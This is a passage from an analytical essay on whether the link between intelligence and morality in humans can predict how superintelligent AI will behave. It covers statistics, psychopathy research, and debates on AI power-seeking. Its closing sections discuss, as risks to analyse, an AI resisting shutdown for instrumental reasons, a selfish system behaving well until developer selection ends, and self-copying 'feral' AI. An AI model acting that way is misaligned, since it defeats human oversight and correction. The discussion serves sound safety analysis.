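The condition that would let researchers generalize from groups to individuals is called *ergodicity*, a term from physics. The psychologist Peter Molenaar used it in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) to argue that his field was neglecting the study of individuals. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) explains that an ergodic process is homogeneous, meaning that everyone has the same averages, variability and correlations, and stationary, meaning that these do not change over time. If both conditions hold, measuring many people once gives the same statistics as measuring one person many times.

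Hamaker and Schuurman give an invented example in which a drink makes every person less anxious by the same amount, yet people who drink more are more anxious. People in the example differ in how anxious they usually are and how much they usually drink, and these differences are enough to break homogeneity.

A person whose intelligence is rising violates the other condition, stationarity. Ergodicity therefore can't justify using differences between people to infer how one mind changes as it gains intelligence. The correlation across people might still hold within that mind, but showing this would require separate evidence.

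Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how much group and individual statistics differ. They used six existing studies that had measured the same people dozens or hundreds of times, mostly with surveys of mood and anxiety. They calculated nine correlations both across people and within each person. Depressed mood and worry, for example, had a correlation of 0.71 across people but only 0.40, on average, within one person. The two correlations were close in four of the nine comparisons, and none clearly reversed direction.

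The correlations for individuals were also two to four times as spread out as those for groups. Some of that gap is expected because each group correlation came from much the same people at a different moment, but the individuals did differ from one another. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, fear and avoidance were positively correlated in every group comparison, while a few individuals were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

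Variation like this matters for a forecast about one system. If higher intelligence improved people's conduct by 0.1 SDs on average, but the effect had an SD of 0.2 across people, about 31 percent of them would behave worse as a result.

Clear reversals occur in real data. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of over 4,000 young people from an existing study of child and adolescent development. During the scans, participants had to press a button quickly but hold back when a stop signal appeared. Mistry and colleagues related brain activity to performance across participants, and then from trial to trial within each participant. The two sets of results differed widely, and some relationships changed direction.

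None of these studies measured intelligence or morality, and they followed short-term fluctuations rather than lasting gains in ability. Their results are a reason to look for direct evidence about people whose ability has risen.

### Raising one person's ability

Nearly everyone becomes much more intelligent during childhood. A fifteen-year-old can solve problems that baffled them at five, even if their IQ, which is relative to age, has not changed. But guilt, attachment and concern for reputation also develop over those ten years, while parents and teachers correct bad behaviour. Childhood development therefore doesn't show how much of the moral change is due to better reasoning.

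Not all the motives that children develop are kind. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (Ahlskog, 2017) cites evidence that altruism towards their own group and spite towards outsiders develop at about the same age. Conduct may also influence ability. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (Pavarini, McKeown and Singh, 2018) describes a study in which young children who helped and shared more did better at school as teenagers. Early school performance did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for early helpfulness.

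Schooling and training can raise ability independently of age, but the gains are small. The Swedish school reform gave boys an average of 0.28 more years of education. If a full year raised IQ by 3 points, the reform would have raised theirs by less than one point. Even if a 0.2 correlation between intelligence and moral conduct were entirely due to intelligence improving conduct, the boys' conduct would have improved by only about 0.01 standard deviations, far too little to detect. Isen and colleagues followed the same people from 17 to 29, but they tracked changes in attitudes, not the effects of a rise in intelligence.

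Experimenters can also change, for a few hours, how well a person's mind works. Pavarini and colleagues review studies in which people who had slept badly cheated more on a trivia test, and people who had just done a tiring attention task cheated more in a game involving money. In another study, people who had practised calming and focusing their minds were more likely to give up their seat to someone in pain.

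These experiments come closer to showing what happens when one mind changes, but psychologists dispute whether self-control gets used up like this. Ahlskog points out that lack of sleep also dulls empathy, so tired people may cheat because they care less. The experiments mostly made people's minds work worse than usual, so they don't show what would happen if someone's reasoning became much better. Pavarini and colleagues do not claim that cognitive enhancement always improves conduct.

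### The debate about cognitive enhancement

Philosophers have argued about what would happen if drugs, implants or genetic changes could make people much more intelligent. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu defend an argument they first made in 2008. They start from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to end it. Most drivers, for example, could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many.

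Technology has increased the harm one person can do, and in a large population some people are bound to want to do it. If only one person in a million did, there would be about 8,000 in the world. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so give these people better weapons sooner. Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity also urgently needs *moral enhancement*, meaning biological ways to strengthen motives such as altruism and a sense of justice.

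The argument doesn't depend on intelligence making anyone morally worse. If enhancement halved the number of people who wanted to release a deadly virus, but made each of those who remained ten times as likely to succeed, there would be five times as many successful attacks. Greater intelligence could therefore make people more moral without making the world safer.

The philosopher John Harris replied that stupidity is at least as dangerous as malice, so cognitive enhancement would reduce the risk overall. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous, but say the danger from malice remains. Harris also cited vaccines as a benefit on the same scale as the harms. Persson and Savulescu answer that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every country, while someone who released a modified virus in major airports could kill as many people much faster.

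Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that faster science could itself make large moral improvements possible. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that holding back cognitive enhancement would hold back moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu answer that we should pursue both kinds of enhancement. They say scientific progress is for the worse in one respect, but they don't call for stopping it.

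In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon question whether the two kinds of enhancement are separate. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at a mind that works well, which takes wisdom as well as knowledge. Their example is Derek, who memorizes sports statistics while his relationships fall apart. He knows more facts than most people, but his mind doesn't work well because he doesn't know how to live. Since wisdom is also a moral good, they conclude that anyone who aims to improve minds in this full sense is partly aiming at moral improvement.

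This changes the definition of enhancement more than the forecast. A drug that improved only memory and reasoning would still have the effects Persson and Savulescu fear, even if Carter and Gordon would call it an incomplete enhancement. Carter and Gordon also accept that someone can know the right thing to do and not do it.

Ahlskog describes a mechanism by which plain mental capacity might help. He treats a person's effort as a limited resource, *G*, which they divide between themselves, the people close to them and everyone else. In a simple version, each gets a share in proportion to how much the person cares about them, with weights *s*, *n* and *w*:

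effort for everyone else = *G* × *w*/(*s* + *n* + *w*)

Someone with weights of 80, 15 and 5 and ten hours of effort would give strangers half an hour. Doubling their capacity would double that to an hour, even though they would care no more about strangers than before. If *w* were zero, strangers would get nothing however capable the person became. Ahlskog says his proposal does not apply to people who have no moral motives.

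Ahlskog says nobody loses from the extra capacity. That is true only if what people do for themselves doesn't hurt others. In the example, the effort this person spends on themselves goes from eight hours to sixteen, and if they are a fraudster, their victims lose. Ahlskog also reports that there is very little research on how existing cognitive enhancers affect helpfulness, so this debate can't supply evidence about what happens to a person's morals when they become much more intelligent.

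### Three ways to compare AI models

The same distinction applies to evidence about AI. People can compare different models at one time, successive models from one developer, or one model before and after it gets more training or more time to think. In all three cases, other things change along with ability, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of greater ability.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else can change |
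|---|---|---|
| Different models at one time | The date | Developer, size, training text, post-training |
| Successive models from one developer | The developer and some of its methods | Size, training text, post-training, the conduct the developer aims for |
| One model with more training | The starting point | Whatever else the new training teaches |
| One model with more time to think | Everything the model has learned | The reasoning it writes before it answers |

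Comparing different models is like comparing different people, and the result can reverse as it did in the typing example. For example, one developer's older and newer models might score 80 and 90 for ability, and 90 and 85 for honesty. Another developer's models might score 50 and 60 for ability, and 60 and 55 for honesty. Across the four models, ability and honesty would have a correlation of 0.88 because the developer with the more capable models also took more care over honesty. Yet each developer's newer model would be more capable and less honest than its older one.

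Comparing one developer's successive models removes that problem but leaves others. The nearest human parallel is two siblings whose parents changed how they raised children between the births. If the newer model behaves better, the reason may be improved post-training (the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves) rather than greater ability.

Researchers can copy a model, train one copy further and leave the other alone, which nobody can do with a person. Any difference between the copies must then come from the training. But training can change a model's conduct as well as its ability, just as growing up changes a child's motives as well as their reasoning. Extra training on mathematics and extra training on sales might raise general ability equally but affect honesty differently. To attribute a moral change to ability, researchers would need to raise ability in several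 ways and find the same change each time.

Giving a model more time to think is the closest we can come to making the same mind smarter. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, can often solve harder problems when it has longer to work, while its weights (the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) stay the same. The extra time also gives it no obvious reason to adopt new final goals. But the improvement lasts only for that task and may be small. Longer reasoning can itself affect conduct, for example by giving the model more chances to notice a loophole. And the human correlations come from comparing people with different test scores, not from comparing one person's quick and careful answers.

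Forecasts about AI usually concern a developer's next system, which will be more capable than earlier ones and also trained differently. The developer's successive models are the most direct guide to how that system will behave, as long as the developer keeps training its systems in a similar way. But if the developer cut back on training for good conduct because its smarter models had always behaved better, it could remove what had made them behave better.

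## Extrapolating beyond the human range

A developer's next system will usually be only somewhat more capable than its last, but a superintelligent machine would be far more capable than any human we have evidence about. Using that evidence to forecast the machine's behavior requires extrapolation, which means predicting values outside the range in which anyone has observed the relation. Range restriction is a separate problem that people sometimes confuse with extrapolation. It arises when researchers study only part of a population, and it usually makes a correlation look too weak. Researchers can often correct for range restriction, but the correction doesn't make extrapolation any safer.

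### Narrow samples

Psychologists often study university students, who vary less in intelligence than the public does. This tends to weaken correlations with intelligence, because if everyone in a sample is about equally intelligent, nearly all the differences in their conduct must come from something else. Dunbar and Linn (1991) illustrate this in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* with 5,000 simulated people whose test scores and job performance had a correlation of 0.60. Among the half with the higher test scores, the correlation was only 0.398.

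The usual correction is a formula that Thorndike published in 1949:

ρ = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation in the narrow sample, *u* is the SD of intelligence in the whole population divided by its SD in the sample, and ρ is the estimated correlation in the whole population. If *r* is 0.2 and *u* is 2, ρ is 0.4/√1.12, or about 0.38.

At a correlation of 0.2, intelligence accounts for 4 parts in 100 of the variance in conduct. Doubling the spread of intelligence quadruples its contribution to 16 parts and leaves the other 96 unchanged. Intelligence then accounts for 16 parts out of 112, or about 14 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38.

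Correcting for a narrow range of IQs favours the optimist. An optimist who found a correlation of 0.2 among students with half the usual spread of IQs would be right to suspect that the real figure was higher. The correction would raise it to 0.38, at which the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the more moral 62 percent of the time, instead of 56 percent. But the correction enlarges a correlation without changing its sign, so it makes negative correlations more negative. It would turn the correlation of −0.02 between intelligence and consequentialist judgement into −0.04.

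Correcting the correlation for range restriction doesn't change the slope. Each extra IQ point goes with the same average difference in conduct in the narrow sample as in the whole population, so the correction doesn't improve the prediction for a person with an IQ of 140.

Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range*, list two conditions for the formula. The relation must be a straight line, and people must be scattered equally widely around it at every level. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested the formula on 913 schoolchildren's test scores that broke one or both conditions. They selected the children on more than one score. The errors reached 37 percent even when the sample kept 70 percent of the children. In one set of scores,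 where the relation became steeper at higher scores, the corrected figure was usually less accurate than the uncorrected one.

The formula is also meant for samples selected on intelligence itself, which Le and Schmidt (2006) describe as rare. Universities, for example, admit people on a mixture of ability, effort and background. In Dunbar and Linn's simulation of selection on a closely related measure, the corrected correlation was 0.54 when the true correlation was 0.60, so the formula can underestimate as well as overestimate.

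The formula also helps test whether range restriction explains why Michels's correlation between psychopathy and IQ was around −0.1 in most individual studies but −0.32 after pooling. For it to explain the whole gap, IQs would have to vary about 3.4 times as much in the pooled group as in a typical study. If the pooled group had the usual SD of 15 points, the typical study would have had an SD of about 4.5, which is implausibly narrow.

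The correction concerns only people whom researchers could have included but didn't, so it doesn't extend to a superintelligent machine. The corrected figure estimates what the researchers would have found in a wider sample of the same population, if the same straight line held throughout.

### Following the line past the data

Suppose that in a study of 1,000 people from the whole population, which avoids range restriction, conduct improves by 0.2 SDs for each SD of intelligence. Let 20 SDs above average represent a superhuman mind. The number is arbitrary, since an IQ that high has no meaning, but we need one for the arithmetic.

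The straight line predicts moral conduct 0.2 × 20 = 4 SDs above average. About one person in 30,000 is at least that far above average, which is roughly a quarter of a million people alive today. Even on the optimist's assumptions, the machine would be only about as moral as those people.

The slope is uncertain, because a different sample of 1,000 people would have given a slightly different one. Its standard error, the typical size of such chance differences, is about 0.031. The usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, or ±0.061, which becomes ±1.2 SDs of conduct for a machine 20 SDs above average in intelligence. If the same slope held that far out, the machine's expected conduct would be between 2.8 and 5.2 SDs above average.

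But this margin takes the straight line for granted. Researchers can test for a bend by adding a squared term:

conduct = 0.2*x* + *cx*²

where *x* is intelligence in SDs above average and *c* is the curvature. If *c* is −0.01, the prediction for someone 2 SDs above average falls by only 0.04 SDs. At 20 SDs it falls by 0.01 × 400 = 4 SDs, which cancels the whole gain.

The researchers would almost certainly miss this bend. In a study of 1,000 people, the standard error of *c* is about 0.022, more than twice the size of the curvature. They would have about a 7 percent chance of detecting it, compared with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the line were straight.

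The table shows the moral conduct, in standard deviations, that five possible relations predict for people and for the imaginary machine. In a study with 1,000 participants, all five would usually fit the data about equally well.

| Shape of the relation | At +1 SD | At +2 SD | At +3 SD | At +20 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| Plateau above +2 SD | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
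| Slight downward bend (*c* = −0.01) | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Reversal above +5 SD (*c* = −0.02) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.42 | −4.0 |
| Slight upward bend (*c* = 0.01) | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 8.0 |

The plateau is hard to detect because it would affect only about 23 of the 1,000 people, those scoring above +2 SD. Their average conduct would be 0.47 if the line continued and 0.40 if it flattened, but the margin of error on an average of 23 people is about ±0.4.

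If the researchers allowed for a bend of unknown size, their margin at 20 SDs would grow from ±1.2 to about ±17. The machine could be far better or far worse than the straight line suggests. Even at 4 SDs, an IQ of 160, the margin would be about ±0.7 on a prediction of 0.8.

Larger studies help less than one might expect. The researchers would need about 38,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a curvature of −0.01. With 700,000 people, about as many as in the Swedish study of brothers, the margin at 20 SDs would shrink to about ±0.7. But relations can bend in more complicated ways, and adding a cubed term to the equation to allow for this would widen the margin to about ±7.5.

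Simplicity is a good reason to use the straight line within the human range, where the five shapes give much the same answers. Researchers studying people have little reason to care about such small bends. In a 2021 analysis of four large studies, Brown and colleagues found a curved relation between intelligence and depression but set it aside as too small to matter, according to *Lack of measurement invariance in mental health assessment across intelligence levels* (Czerwiński, Konarski and Atroszko, 2025). Brown and colleagues required a bend to explain 1 percent of the variance. A curvature of −0.01 explains 0.02 percent. But a bend just below the threshold, with a curvature of about 0.07, would change the prediction at 20 SDs by 28 SDs.

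For some proxies, the line has to flatten. If 5 percent of men of average intelligence had a criminal conviction and the figure fell by 2 percentage points for each SD above the average, it would reach zero at 2.5 SDs and could fall no further.

### The most intelligent people

Studies of very intelligent people could at least show whether the slope relating morality to intelligence changes near the top of the human range, but they need large samples. If the slope is 0.2 at every level, the correlation among people with IQs above 130 will be only about 0.07, because they differ so little in intelligence. A study would need about 1,650 such people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation. A small study of gifted people that finds no correlation is therefore no evidence of a plateau.

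The largest study of the shape of the relation concerns crime. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, published by Joseph Schwartz and colleagues in 2015, used official records for Finnish men born in 1987. It found mostly straight-line relations, with some signs of a bend among the least and most able men. According to Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the study covered offences committed between the ages of 15 and 21 by more than 20,000 men, nearly everyone eligible. Crime fell steadily as IQ rose, but at the highest levels the decline seemed to stop or even reverse slightly.

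That reversal is limited evidence, because on the bell curve only about 27 of 20,000 men would score more than 3 SDs above average. Crime was also least common among very able men, so the rate had less room to fall. An American study, Mears and Cochran's *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?* (2013), found a differently shaped curve, with less offending at both low and high IQs. The two studies' results are roughly similar at the bottom of the range but differ at the top, the end that matters for extrapolation.

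For *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson sought out exceptionally intelligent people. He compared 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 with 756 others who averaged 115.4. Both groups reported whether they had committed any of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. Contrary to his expectations, a larger share of the high-IQ group admitted to offences, and they admitted to more of them. The share who reported at least one white-collar crime rose by about 3 percentage points with each 10-point IQ band, though that category included copying copyrighted material.

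Oleson's result would suggest a reversal within the human range if it held for very intelligent people generally, but his sample can't show that it does. He recruited the high-IQ group from a high-IQ society, elite universities and prisons, while the control group included no prisoners. The groups also answered seven years apart, and he estimated some people's IQs from their education or occupation. Oleson and Chappell (2012) report that the high-IQ group had more arrests but fewer convictions for eight violent or dangerous acts. Either these people were better at avoiding conviction or courts treated them more leniently. Either way, conviction records would make very intelligent people look better behaved than they were.

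A bend can also come from the questionnaire. Czerwiński and colleagues looked for one in the relation between intelligence and mental health, using two American surveys with 8,474 and 6,472 people. They found one, but they also found that answers were less closely tied to the underlying condition among more intelligent people. The same score could therefore mean different things at different levels of intelligence, and the bend might not be real. They warn that this could distort straight-line results too. Questionnaires about moral values may have the same problem, and it would be worse for a machine that had learned from text how people answer them.

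### Why the most intelligent are rarely the most moral

When two traits are correlated, the people who rank highest on one are seldom those who rank highest on the other. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives the example of basketball, where height is a great advantage. Players in the NBA, the top American league, average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet thousands of American men taller than that don't play in it. The fastest servers in tennis aren't the best players either.

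One possible reason is that too much of a useful trait becomes a drawback, as when very tall players lose agility. Lewis's explanation works even if more of the trait is always better. Suppose wealth depended equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two were unrelated. Among ten people 4 SDs above average in intelligence, probably none would be exceptionally conscientious. But there might be 500 people at 3 SDs, and the richest person would probably be an exceptionally conscientious member of that larger group, even though the ten would be richer on average.

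The effect is much stronger at a correlation of 0.2. In a group of 1,000 people, the most intelligent would have about a 0.6 percent chance of also being the most moral, compared with 0.1 percent if the traits were unrelated. The most intelligent person would typically be about 3.2 SDs above average in intelligence but only 0.65 SDs above average in moral conduct. Likewise, the most moral person would have an expected IQ of about 110.

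This refutes only the claim that the smartest mind will be the morally best one, though it is sometimes used as an argument against the optimist. It follows from the straight-line relationship, in which average conduct rises with intelligence at every level. Lewis says that with no other information one should bet on the taller of two basketball players. An optimist who expects a more capable machine to be better on average can therefore accept everything he says. His argument should worry someone who plans to choose the most capable of many candidate systems and assumes that this will also select for good conduct, since nearly all the selection would be for capability.

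### Rockets and the need for a mechanism

In an online exchange about the orthogonality thesis, one critic argued that it is unwise to extend a correlation between IQ and crime to superintelligence, and compared intelligence to the size of rockets. Large rockets such as the Saturn V blow up less often than the small ones that start-up companies build, and the very small ones used in war blow up routinely. Nobody would conclude from this that a rocket a hundred times bigger than the Saturn V must be safe.

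The person replying said we know why large rockets are safer. An explosion costs more, so their builders spend more on testing. The person saw no similar explanation for why intelligent people behave better, since their brains aren't tested more than other people's, and asked why machines should be different.

That is a fair request, but anyone who replies this way has conceded the main point. We know not to trust the giant rocket because we understand the cause well enough to see that size by itself doesn't make a rocket safe. If we don't know the cause in the human case, we don't know whether the pattern will continue. The parallel may also be closer than the reply implies. Brains aren't tested as rockets are, but more intelligent people do tend to spend longer in school, and some of their better conduct may come from what they learned there.

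Extrapolation can be reasonable when people understand the mechanism behind a relation and know that it works the same way outside the observed range. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead because gravity will work then as it does now. A spring may stretch one centimetre for each kilogram under light loads, but an engineer who knows how metal behaves would expect a heavy enough load to deform it permanently, even if no one had ever overloaded that spring. Measurements at light loads wouldn't be enough to find this limit.

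Some proposed mechanisms for the human correlation would have no obvious limit. In Ahlskog's model, a person's effort for strangers keeps growing in proportion to their capacity as long as what they care about stays the same. Prudence has a limit, because it favours cooperation only until someone can do better alone. If prudence explains most of the human correlation, the correlation should stop holding at about that point, and no human study includes anyone who has reached it.

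## Motives that nearly all humans share

Even a mechanism with no upper limit could fail in a machine if it depends on something only humans have. In Ahlskog's model, extra capacity helps strangers only if the person cares about them at least a little. Nearly everyone in the human studies does care a little, so the studies can't show how much depends on that concern.

A factor that is the same in everyone can't correlate with anything. Suppose someone measures the top speeds of a thousand cars, all with fuel in the tank. Engine power will predict speed, but the presence of fuel won't, because no car lacks it. A powerful car with an empty tank still won't go fast. The correction for range restriction can't reveal the effect of fuel, because there is no correlation for it to enlarge.

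### When intelligence multiplies a motive

Suppose intelligence improves conduct only by helping people to act on social motives such as attachment and guilt. The simplest model is

moral conduct = 0.2 × intelligence × social motive

with conduct and intelligence in SDs above average, and the motive set at 1 for a typical person. The model leaves out everything else that affects conduct, including the fact that a kinder person of average intelligence will usually behave better.

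| Social motive | Slope of conduct on intelligence | Conduct at +2 SD | Conduct at +20 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (typical person) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 (weak) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0 (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (wants to hurt people) | −0.2 | −0.4 | −4 |

Suppose that conduct equals 0.2 × social motive × intelligence. If everyone in a study has a social motive of 1, the researchers will report that conduct equals 0.2 × intelligence, which is correct for every participant. But greater intelligence does not improve the conduct of a mind whose social motive is zero, and it worsens the conduct of a malicious mind, whose social motive is negative, since a clever bully can do more harm than a stupid one.

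The same data would fit a model in which the two factors add up:

moral conduct = 0.2 × intelligence + (social motive − 1)

Under this formula, a mind with no social motive starts one SD lower, but intelligence still improves its conduct at the usual rate. At +20 SD in intelligence, its conduct is 3 SDs above average, instead of the 0 predicted by the other formula. As long as everyone's motive is 1, the two formulas make identical predictions, so even a study of a million people couldn't tell them apart.

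Real motives vary somewhat, but a little variation makes their effect on the slope only slightly easier to detect. If the motive had an SD of 0.1 and no relationship with intelligence, the slope would be 0.18 instead of 0.20 for someone one SD below average in motive. Even with perfect measures, a study of 1,000 people would have only about a 10 percent chance of detecting this difference, and an 80 percent chance would require about 19,000 people.

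### Why people's motives are alike

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that people everywhere share the same basic mental machinery. Yudkowsky later popularized the argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, needs many genes that work together, but sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes. If an adaptation needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in 1,000 would inherit all ten. For 90 percent of people to have the adaptation, about 99 percent would have to carry each gene.

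A new gene that works only alongside nine others gives hardly any advantage until those nine are common. Natural selection can therefore build complex adaptations only from genes that nearly everyone has. If guilt and attachment are complex adaptations, nearly everyone should have the mechanisms that produce them.

The argument supports fewer conclusions about how strongly the machinery operates. Appetites differ, for example, even though everyone has a stomach. The argument also allows a simple genetic switch to change which machinery develops, as happens with sex differences. So some social motives could still be very weak in a minority of people.

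In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into three parts: values we share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. The mammalian values include attachment, playfulness and love. On this account, some of the roots of human decency are older than human reasoning, and a machine that matched only our reasoning would lack them. Sarma and Hay warn against *anthropomorphic bias*, the assumption that any AI will resemble us, but suggest that developers might give a system mammalian values as a starting point. Their list of mammalian emotions also includes anger and territoriality, so a system that faithfully copied them would also reproduce some of our conflicts.

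### People with weak social motives

Many people high in psychopathic traits feel little guilt or empathy, so studying them comes close to testing whether intelligence multiplies the effect of social motives on conduct or adds to it. Higher intelligence should improve their conduct less than other people's if it multiplies the effect, and should improve everyone's conduct equally if it adds to it.

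Muñoz, Frick and colleagues (2008), in *Verbal Ability and Delinquency*, found what the multiplication model predicts, and more. They gave a vocabulary test to 100 boys in an American detention centre and asked about their crimes and their callous-unemotional traits, such as not caring about other people's feelings. Among the less callous boys, those with better vocabularies reported less violence, but callous boys with better vocabularies reported the most. This reversal accounted for only about 4 percent of the variance in violence that the other factors left unexplained, and it did not appear for non-violent offences.

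Muñoz and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, the most intelligent psychopathic prisoners had the most serious criminal histories, while the most intelligent of the other prisoners had the least serious. The other study followed children with conduct problems for four years. Higher intelligence went with less persistent problems in most of them, but with more persistent problems in those who had a parent with antisocial personality disorder.

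A much larger study gave less consistent results. In Palo Alto University's *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending*, Ashley Hampton and others followed 1,354 young people arrested for serious offences in Philadelphia and Phoenix. At the first interview, those with both higher IQs and more psychopathic traits reported the most offending, whether aggressive or for money. Three years after that interview, this was true only of offending for money, and after seven years only of aggressive offending. Because the pattern was inconsistent, some of the results are probably due to chance.

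Other researchers have found the opposite. Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin (2013), in *Examination of Intelligence as a Compensatory Factor in Non-Criminal Psychopathy*, asked 372 American students about 16 kinds of crime, of which drunk driving was the most common. Students with more psychopathic traits had committed more crimes, but the link was weaker among the more intelligent. The effects were modest, and one of the 12 analyses showed the reverse. Kim, Xu and Neumann (2024), in *Assessment of Psychopathy Among Justice-Involved Adult Males With Low Versus Average Intelligence*, found the most violent offences among psychopathic men with IQs below 85. According to Fegadel and Jennings, in *Intelligence (IQ) and Crime*, a 2004 study by Walsh and others also found that psychopathic participants with low IQs were the most violent.

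The samples may explain part of the disagreement. A bright offender who is good at avoiding arrest may end up in detention only after committing many crimes, which would make intelligent detainees look worse than intelligent offenders in general. But this should affect callous and less callous boys alike, so it probably doesn't explain why Muñoz and colleagues found opposite patterns in the two groups. "High" ability also means different things in different studies. The boys in detention averaged between 77 and 88 on a vocabulary scale where the public averages 100, so many of the high scorers among them were probably no better than the public average.

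Psychopathy also combines several traits, and the multiplication model is about only one of them, the lack of concern for others. Wall and colleagues measured coldheartedness separately and found that intelligence did not change its link with crime. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues (2019) studied 269 Swedish prisoners and found the same for a scale that covers lack of remorse and empathy. Intelligence made a difference only for charm and manipulativeness, which were linked to more aggression among the more intelligent men. But the whole statistical model explained only 2.9 percent of the variance in aggression, and most of the men scored zero for these traits.

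The results for coldness are only weak evidence against the multiplication model. More intelligent people did not behave better overall in either sample, so there was no benefit for coldness to remove.

Prudence could explain why intelligence sometimes reduces crime among psychopathic people, since even selfish people who plan ahead have reasons to stay out of prison. Wall and colleagues note that such people may cheat their way through university, or flatter and backstab their way up a company, without breaking any law. They also describe a 1977 study that recruited psychopathic people through advertisements. The recruits were more intelligent than psychopathic prisoners usually are, and had been arrested about as often but convicted less. In another study, teenagers with severe conduct problems and higher verbal IQs were less prone to impulsive violence but committed more planned theft.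 If intelligence often replaces impulsive offences with planned ones or with legal misconduct, a study's result will depend on which behaviour it counts.

These studies don't show which formula is right, but they give little reason to expect intelligence to make up for a missing motive. Even the coldest participants probably had some social motives, and all of them could expect punishment if caught.

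### Whether machines would want to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They are answering the common worry that intelligent machines will be greedy for power, as some intelligent people are. Our ancestors competed for status and mates, and intelligence helped them win. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they do not need a survival instinct or the drive to dominate that can come with it.

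Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

The argument also applies to kindness. Natural selection produced parental love, loyalty to friends and guilt about cheating them, so if a machine lacks the drive to dominate because it did not evolve, it lacks these motives too. In the multiplication model, removing both the evolved vices and the evolved virtues leaves a motive of 0, so greater intelligence would make the machine neither kinder nor crueller. An optimist who cites human data to show that intelligent machines will be kind can't dismiss the human data on ambition on the grounds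 that machines did not evolve.

Zador and LeCun say that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. They don't claim that machines will be kind, so their reassurance depends on people choosing the goals well and on machines keeping to them.

They also overlook that a machine might seek power as a means to something else. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation and resources help with almost any final goal. A system whose job is to keep a factory running all year has a reason to avoid being switched off in March, even if it doesn't fear death. More computing power and money would also help it do that job.

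A machine without evolved motives could still have a practical reason to seek power, whatever its goal. It would have a practical reason to be kind only while it needed people's cooperation or their opposition could hinder it. A lack of evolved motives would therefore weaken our reason to expect kindness more than our reason to expect power-seeking. The practical reason to seek power is weaker for a system whose goals end with each short task, because extra resources would rarely be worth the effort of getting them.

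### Whether selection could make AI selfish

AI systems may not have evolved by natural selection yet, but the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that they will. Natural selection requires only variation, differences in how well the variants survive and spread, and inheritance of those differences. AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions. Since natural selection usually favours selfishness, Hendrycks expects selfish AI systems to outcompete others.

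Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet the three conditions too. Breeders produced many gentle and obedient breeds by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. Blind natural selection favours traits that help an animal survive and reproduce by itself, whereas domestication favours the traits the breeder wants. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

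Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that selection by people need not favour a drive for self-preservation and dominance.

They argue that market competition need not favour it either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and a bad crash can ruin an airline. They admit that AI differs from aviation, since AI has far more uses and engineers don't fully understand how the systems work. But early farmers bred useful crops without knowing about genes, although breeding occasionally produced a poisonous potato.

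The comparison with airlines works less well when the fault is hidden. Passengers can see that a plane has crashed, but a developer who selects for good behaviour can see only the behaviour. A selfish system that understood how its developer was selecting might behave well until selection was over. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument assumes a system that is already selfish, so it can't explain how selfishness arises. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks. But a system that wanted to survive only as a means to its goal could behave in the same way, and they set that possibility aside in their paper.

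Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could take over if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, and if the copies vary. That selection could favour systems that resist being switched off. They warn against treating the risk of selfish AI as negligible.

### Whether intelligence can be separated from values

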